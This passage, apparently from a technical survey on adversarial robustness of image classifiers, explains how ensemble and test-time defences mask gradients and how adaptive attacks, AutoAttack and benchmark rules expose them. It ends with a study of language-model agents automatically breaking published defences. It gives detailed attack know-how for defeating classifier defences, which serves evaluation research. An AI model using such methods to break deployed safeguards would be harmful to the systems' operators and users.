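Two later ensembles support their conclusion. One trained each network on a different yes-or-no question about the class, then chose the class whose code was closest to the list of answers. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, which is enough for an attacker to turn every image the same grey. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues traced the masking to unstable logarithms in the final calculation. They removed the logarithms, then used a better loss and repeated attacks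 to reduce accuracy at 0.031 to under 5%.

The other ensemble took a majority vote between one normal network and two with weights and activations rounded to a few bits. PGD on the average of their probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5% with perturbations of up to 0.031, even though the defence chose labels by vote.

### Switching between networks at random

Random switching takes less computation than averaging because it runs only one network per image. Suppose a perturbation fools three of ten networks. A majority vote still gives the right label, but a random choice gives the wrong one 30% of the time. An attacker who can try ten times against random switching has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the perturbation fools seven of the ten networks, the vote always fails and switching fails 70% of the time.

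Switching therefore leaves each network's boundary unchanged, and a perturbation succeeds with probability equal to the share of networks it fools. In the example with separate pixels, an ℓ∞ attacker fools all three classifiers at once, so switching doesn't help. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.6 can fool only one of the three, so it succeeds a third of the time against switching but never against the average.

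The usual attack on a randomised ensemble is EOT, which averages the gradient over the random choice of network. If two networks have opposite gradients, the average is zero, and EOT can miss that an attacker who targeted only one network could fool it and succeed half the time. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that adaptive PGD can overstate the robustness of these ensembles for similar reasons, and introduced an attack that considers the members one at a time.

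### Training on other networks' perturbations

In one-step adversarial training, a network can learn to bend its own gradient instead of becoming robust. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2017, removes this shortcut by also using perturbations from other networks:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ_fixed, x, y))

The adversarial example x_adv is computed using the weights θ_fixed of a network that has finished training. Changing the new network's gradient therefore does not change x_adv, and the new network can lower its loss on x_adv only by classifying it correctly. Using several fixed networks makes it harder for the new network to learn the quirks of any one of them. Kurakin and colleagues judged that this method largely overcomes adversarial training's tendency to mask gradients.

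Kariyappa and Qureshi compared the method with GAL on CIFAR-10. They used five ResNet-20 networks and perturbations transferred from a separately trained ensemble. Each robust accuracy is the lowest measured across five attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
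| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Ensemble adversarial training gave more protection than GAL and reduced clean accuracy by only one percentage point. The method was designed to defend against black-box attacks, and these results do not cover white-box attacks. The fixed networks supply only some of the perturbations that could fool the new network, and a white-box attacker can search for the rest.

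Stronger transferred attacks also weaken the method. In the same experiment at ε = 0.09, accuracy was 44.3% under one-step FGSM and 30.5% under an iterative attack with momentum, which averages gradients from successive steps. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of the substitute network. One of Tramèr and colleagues' networks won the first round of the 2017 defence competition, but they later acknowledged that more elaborate black-box attacks considerably reduced their networks' accuracy. Their method prevents one way of learning to mask gradients, but does not replace multi-step adversarial training.

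### Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one

MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a second network to recover clean accuracy. It combines the class probabilities of the two networks as

p = α·p_robust + (1 − α)·p_ordinary

Suppose that an image shows a deer and the robust network has weight α = 0.6. On the clean image, the robust network wrongly gives "frog" 45% and "deer" 40%, but the ordinary network gives "deer" 98% and "frog" 1%, so the mixture outputs "deer" by 63% to 27%. Under attack, the ordinary network gives "frog" 100%, but the robust network gives "deer" 85% and "frog" 10%, so the mixture outputs "deer" by 51% to 46%.

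If the robust network had preferred "deer" by only 70% to 20%, the mixture would have failed. The ordinary network can shift the difference between two classes by at most 1 − α, so the label is safe whenever the robust network's lead is greater than

(1 − α)/α

which is 67 percentage points here. This holds even if the attacker controls the ordinary network's output completely. Masked gradients in the ordinary network therefore cannot invalidate it, although the robust network's lead under attack still has to be measured reliably.

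Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even on attacked images. MixedNUTS exaggerates this difference by applying a nonlinear function with three adjustable parameters to the robust network's scores, then mixes the result with an ordinary network's output, without further training of either network. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy, measured with attacks adapted to the mixture. Among the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* lists for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the mixture comes closest to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier. The robustness comes from the adversarially trained network, so the method is useful only to a developer who already has one.

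### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble out of a single network. The defence has three parts:

1. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise and small random changes, enlarges the copies to a common size and gives them all to the network together.
2. Small classifiers attached to intermediate layers each predict a label, in addition to the network's final layer.
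3. A voting rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the median for each class or another high-ranking score instead of the average.

Intermediate layers are used because perturbations that fooled the final layer often did not change the predictions of earlier layers. As with the separate-pixel classifiers, this result does not show what happens when an attacker targets all the layers together.

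A ResNet-152, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned without adversarial training, reportedly reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, which is high for a network trained this way. Adding some adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%, both above the records of the time. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as the target class, which researchers often take as a sign of real robustness.

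Jie Zhang and colleagues tested the defence again later in 2024 and found severe gradient masking, caused by its randomness and its voting rule. The random changes make each gradient noisy. The median is also a problem because it depends on only one prediction at a time. Suppose three layers favour the right class by margins of 2, 5 and 9. The median's gradient shows only how to reduce the 5. Once that margin falls below 2, the gradient switches to another layer, and the next step may undo part of the last one. An attacker can deal with the noise through EOT, and can follow the gradient of a plain average instead of the median, much as BPDA replaces a rounding step.

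Zhang and colleagues used standard adaptive techniques to reduce robust accuracy from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both, at the same budget of 8/255. Most of the apparent robustness therefore came from masking. The recognisable changes in the attacked images were also misleading, because a network's gradients can look meaningful to people even when its decision boundary passes close to most images.

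## Testing whether a defence works

To claim robustness, a defender has to show that every attack within the budget fails, so a single successful attack disproves the claim. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore advise defenders to try as hard as they can to break their own defence once they have finished it. Random testing is a poor substitute. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

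### The order of the tests

The checklist by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues and the work that followed it suggest this procedure:

1. State the threat model.
2. Attack the whole pipeline, from the original image to the final label.
3. Check that the attacks have converged.
4. Run a standard suite of attacks, such as AutoAttack.
5. Design an adaptive attack for this particular defence.
6. Report the lowest accuracy found, counting an image as safe only if it survived every attack.

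The threat model has to include the attacker's goal, since causing any error is easier than causing a chosen one. For the attacker's knowledge, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. A defence may still keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out from the outputs. Fresh random numbers for each image meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the scores fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by comparing observed scores with expected ones.

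A recent example shows why the second step matters. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, put small filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and train them so that their gradients point in different directions. Their first results include 74.3% accuracy for a ResNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 12 points above MeanSparse's record at that perturbation size. But the attacker in this test knew the classifier and not the filters, so the figure measures how poorly perturbations transfer from the bare classifier to the filtered one. Guesmi and Shafique also ran adaptive attacks, which are the appropriate test of white-box robustness.

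An attack has converged when doubling the number of steps no longer lowers accuracy. The tester should also vary the step size and the starting point. A weak attack can converge too, because an attack that follows a useless gradient does no better with 1,000 steps than with ten. The tester can check the attack by running it on an undefended copy of the network, or on a defence that others have already broken. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct check. The tester builds a two-class problem from the defended classifier, in which adversarial examples certainly exist, and runs the same attack on it. If the attack doesn't find those examples, its failure on the original problem is no evidence of robustness.

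The last step requires the tester to combine attacks image by image:

robust accuracy = average over images of min over attacks (1 if the label is still correct, 0 if not)

Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 6 in a set of ten, and another fools images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 40% under the first attack and 50% under the second, but the model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under both, so the robust accuracy is 20%.

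### AutoAttack's four components

Many early evaluations went wrong because the defender chose the attack's settings badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that the defender has no settings to choose. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the classifier still gets right after the previous attacks. The last column of the table shows each attack's worst result, which is the largest gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy it left and the accuracy that the best of the four left on the same network.

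| Attack | How it searches | What it catches | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | 100 steps of PGD with a self-adjusting step size | Defences tested with too few steps or a bad step size | 89 |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | The same, aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn | Gradients that vanish because the scores are too large | Under 12 |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label | Errors close to the image that a search for the highest loss passes over | 59 |
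| Square Attack | 5,000 random changes, keeping those that help | Gradients that are missing or misleading | 70 |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget, so it can explore the whole box of allowed perturbations. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving. After halving the step size, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

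The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, measures how far the true class is ahead without depending on the size of the scores:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the true class scores 12 and the next two score 5 and 2, the loss is −7/10, or −0.7. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.7, so very large scores do not remove its gradient the way they did in defensive distillation. The targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen class and adjusts the denominator. Trying several targets helps because an untargeted attack may push towards the wrong class. On one CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted attack left 49.0% accuracy and the targeted version left 37.3%.

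Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those. The exception was the locally linear network of Qin and colleagues, who had tested it using PGD with 180 restarts and measured an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under the first of the four attacks and 0.0% under the second. Another had 29.1% under the strongest single attack and 26.9% under all four combined, so combining attacks matters even when one of them works well.

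Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Randomised defences need a different version, which averages gradients over 20 runs and leaves out the FAB attack because the images FAB produces barely cross the decision boundary.

### What RobustBench accepts

*VanillaBench* describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, exclude three kinds of classifier because no standard attack tests them reliably:

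- Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero. Gradient attacks fail on them, and BPDA needs a stand-in chosen for each defence.
- Classifiers with random steps at inference. Randomness adds noise to both gradient-based and black-box attacks, and averaging does not always remove it. The label can also change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy no longer has a single meaning.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Backpropagating through the loop is very difficult or expensive, and attacks usually need a loss designed by hand.

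Developers must also publish a paper and give the organisers the trained weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. An entry without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the table lists the lower accuracy next to the AutoAttack result.

These rules exclude most input transformations and purifiers, including any that work, so the ranking mainly compares forms of adversarial training. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for reliable figures, and say they will relax the rules if standard tests for the excluded defences appear. Unreliable results can still enter the ranking, as MeanSparse's did before an adaptive attack removed its gain.

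AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack, which does not use gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. A network that used k-winners-take-all prompted this warning. This activation function keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the gradient is a poor guide for an attack. The network's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, with Square Attack alone responsible for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced accuracy to 7.4%.

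### Warning signs

Some results contradict what must be true of any classifier, so they show that the attack is flawed. A reader can look for them in a published table without running any experiments.

| Sign | Why it points to a faulty test |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does worse, its step size is wrong or the gradient is misleading. |
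| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can run every black-box attack too, and knows more. |
| Accuracy stays above zero at an unlimited budget | The attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Even at ε = 0.5, every image can become the same grey, which leaves 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. |
| Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss | Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely change a label unless adversarial examples are common. A working gradient attack should find those easily. |
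| Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows | A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and more. |

To check for the fourth sign, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. The fifth is easiest to see on a plot of accuracy against the perturbation budget, with the budget axis extended until every attack succeeds.

A defence that shows one of these signs is not necessarily worthless. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack. These included the network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 90.6% accuracy under APGD and 88.6% under Square Attack. The gradient attacks had missed some errors, but most of the network's robustness was real. The absence of warning signs does not establish robustness either. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues stress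 that a useless defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

### An audit of an invented result

In this invented example, researchers report 68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their defence rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels and passes the image to an adversarially trained network that outputs unusually large scores. They computed their attacks on the network alone and then rounded the attacked images. An auditor repeats the test on 1,000 images.

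| Stage | Attack (invented results) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-step PGD on the network alone, the published claim | 68% |
| 2 | FGSM on the network alone, also published | 63% |
| 3 | Square Attack on the whole pipeline | 55% |
| 4 | 100-step PGD on the whole pipeline, using BPDA | 47% |
| 5 | The same with 1,000 steps and five random starts | 44% |
| 6 | The same with the targeted DLR loss | 36% |
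| 7 | All attacks combined, image by image | 34% |

The second stage needs no computation because the researchers published the FGSM result. FGSM beat PGD, which a single-step attack should not do, so something is interfering with the iterative attack. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full budget, which pushes many of them over a rounding threshold, while rounding erases much of PGD's finer pattern.

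In the third stage, Square Attack, which does not use gradients, finds errors that both gradient attacks missed. This confirms that the published test was too weak but does not explain why. The fourth stage shows that it was weak partly because the gradient attacks ignored the rounding. A gradient attack that accounts for the rounding is stronger than Square Attack.

The drop from 47% to 44% shows that the attack had not converged after 100 steps. The auditor then doubles the steps to 2,000, and accuracy stays at 44%. The attack has now converged, but the auditor still has to change the loss, because the large scores made the usual gradient vanish on some images. The new loss reveals errors on another 80 of them.

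After the sixth stage, 360 images are still classified correctly, but earlier attacks had fooled 20 of these, which leaves 340. The auditor then checks the final set of attacks by increasing the budget. Accuracy falls to 11% at 16/255 and 0% at 64/255, as it should.

Another test removes the rounding to measure what it contributed. The same adversarially trained network still keeps 35% accuracy. The rounding therefore added nothing to its robustness, and half of the claimed 68% accuracy was due to ineffective attacks. The other half seems to come from adversarial training, although a better attack could still lower it.

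### Designing an adaptive attack

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether these tests were good enough by attacking thirteen defences, each based on a different idea, from three leading conferences. They broke all of them. Many of the original adaptive tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one.

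For each defence, the researchers first looked in its paper for reasons the tests might have missed a weakness, then studied the code. They turned these suspicions into a loss that an attack could optimise, chose a method for optimising it, and revised both after each failure. They published the failed attempts alongside the final attacks because earlier papers had shown only successful attacks, which made the method hard to learn. All but one of the defences' developers replied, and those who did accepted that the attacks worked.

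Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues describe six recurring lessons, and indicate which defences illustrate each:

- Attack the complete defence, or something close to it, especially any preprocessing (seven defences).
- Find the one or two components that matter and target those (six).
- Change the objective if that makes the attack easier, for example by aiming for a particular wrong class or for the inner features of another image (six).
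- Make sure that a higher loss really means a better attack (five).
- Try different ways to optimise the loss, including black-box methods (five).
- When combining a defence with adversarial training, train against a strong adaptive attack (three).

The fourth lesson applies even to the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the true class. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with a probability of 20% and each of the nine other classes with about 9%. The label is still correct, although the loss is 1.61. A second perturbation leaves the true class with 45% and one other class with 55%, which makes the label wrong but gives a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises this loss selects the first perturbation and fails. An attack that maximises the difference between the highest score among the other classes and the true class's score succeeds, because that difference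 is positive only for the second perturbation.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the thirteen defences with consistently simpler methods than the developers had tried. They started with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and added complications only when it failed, since a simple attack is easier to diagnose. They needed no new techniques, so they blamed the way researchers test defences rather than a lack of tools. Four years later, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reached the same conclusion about that defence. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

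### Nine defences that optimise at test time

RobustBench excludes classifiers that run an optimisation loop, but they still need testing. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine defences that adjust either the image or the network each time they classify an input. Their most useful step was to also attack the underlying network without the defence. Except where noted, the results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

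| What the defence does for each image | Computing time | Reported | Retested | Network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a differential equation inside the network | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Takes one gradient step towards a learned objective | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Increases confidence in the predicted label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes the image look less adversarial to a detector | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
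| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrects the network's inner activations (at 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Restores image structure learned from a separate task | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Makes altered copies of the image give similar predictions | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

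The reported figure in the sixth row comes from a reproduction by Croce, Gowal and colleagues; the original claim was 50%. Four defences made a robust network slightly weaker, and one made no difference. The other four improved networks that started with almost no robustness. The best of these reached 33.7%, about ten points below the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. It took 176 times as long to classify an image as the network it protected did alone.

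The defence in the third row could not have worked, because it leaves the decision boundary in place. It changes each image to make the network more confident in the label it has already chosen. Higher confidence flattens the loss, which hinders any attack that uses gradients or probabilities. Croce, Gowal and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and found the same 66.6% accuracy with and without the defence. Perturbations transferred from the undefended network reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

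They also found that AutoAttack can mislead testers who compute attacks on a robust network and transfer them to a defended version. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the network or the network was already wrong, so most of the transferred images are clean. For the defence in the first row, the underlying network still classified 53.9% of images correctly under attack and had misclassified roughly 15% from the start, so about 69% of the transferred images were unaltered. Accuracy on this set was 60.9%, which looked like an improvement. When the researchers instead transferred the highest-loss perturbation for every image, including perturbations that had failed to fool the underlying network, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

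For loops that are hard to differentiate, they recommend trying several stand-ins for the gradient. Against the defence in the last row, they averaged the gradients at the loop's intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the final image. For random defences, they suggest fixing the random numbers to see how much randomness contributes. In the eighth row, doing so lowered accuracy only from 58.4% to 56.4%.

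### Measuring accuracy at every budget

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label, which provides the accuracy at every budget from a single run. If d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation found for image x, then

robust accuracy at ε = share of images with d(x) > ε

where d(x) is zero for an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Suppose the values for five images are 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is 60% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255.

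In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues combined several such attacks and kept the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. An algorithm chose which attacks to run, and for how long, within a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. They built the combinations using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others.

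At the standard budgets, the largest combination lowered accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did for 29 of the 30 networks under the ℓ2 norm, but for only 13 under ℓ∞. On the 13 test networks, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower under the combination than under AutoAttack for ℓ2, and 0.2 points higher for ℓ∞. The difference was largest for an ImageNet network from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which scored 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination at an ℓ2 budget of 3. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the best available test for ordinary ℓ∞ defences, but it can overstate robustness to a norm that the network was not trained against.

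The full curve also shows how much a ranking depends on the chosen budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places, but they found only one pair that changed order above the standard budget. A developer who expects an attacker to use the standard ℓ∞ budget or more can mostly rely on the existing ranking.

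More queries can only lower a defence's curve, so a developer can reject a weak candidate early. If the candidate's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, further queries cannot raise it. The candidate is therefore less robust than the established defence was measured to be, though a new attack could lower the established defence's curve too.

All the attacks in the collection use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks do not properly test defences that mask gradients. A smooth, complete curve can be just as wrong as a single figure, so the tester has to rule out masking before relying on the curve.

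### Automating the attacker

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and outsiders never design one for most published defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured whether AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, could do the work. In the final version, published at ICML 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of real defences and 87% of simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% and 75%. Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences as Sonnet 3.5 even though the two did almost equally well on the simplified ones, so success on simplified defences was a poor guide to success on real code.

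To build the benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025, preprint) started from 612,495 research papers, narrowed these to 1,652 that might describe a defence, and then to 211 that offered code and differed enough from each other. After several hours of work on each, they could run the code for only 46 papers, which gave 51 implementations. The 24 simplified defences are published methods that had been rewritten for a Google course on testing robustness to make them easy to analyse.

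The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It breaks a defence if robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy. The researchers divided the task into four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. The best agent in the preprint, Claude Sonnet 3.7, got this far on the 51 real defences:

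| Step | Defences that passed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Attack with FGSM | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 happened before the agent had launched any attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. When gradients were misleading, the agent never found the right correction. The failures are therefore better evidence of problems with old research code and of the agent's limits than of the defences' strength.

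These results are for 2025 models, and newer ones are much better at writing code, so the percentages are best treated as a minimum for what current agents can do. The project's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model more recent than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These results already weaken the conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but do not refute it. Ordinary PGD may have been enough to break some of the defences, and cutting accuracy to half its clean value is easier than finding the true accuracy under attack. An agent that reduced the invented defence's accuracy from 68% to 43% would have succeeded by this standard, because 43% is less than half the clean accuracy of 88%, but it would still have overestimated the defence's true accuracy under attack by nine points.

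In the preprint, an attempted attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, far less than training a robust network, so developers can afford to run many attempts before publishing, and reviewers can repeat them. A successful attack is easy to verify, because anyone can pass the altered images through the classifier and count the errors. A failed attack proves little, especially if the agent could not run the code. Automated screening has a similar limitation. Talluri reports that a quick check for gradient masking was right about 92% of the configurations it flagged, but this does not show how many cases it missed.

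Automation may help most with reimplementing defences, the dullest part of the work. When Athalye and colleagues examined the defences from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long reimplementing them as attacking them. Developers can save testers much of this work by publishing the exact network they tested and a one-line script that runs the complete defence on an image. Developers also have reason to hold back some tests while they build a defence. If they adjust it repeatedly until a particular attack suite or agent fails, the defence may work only against that test, just as networks trained on one-step attacks learned to defeat FGSM.
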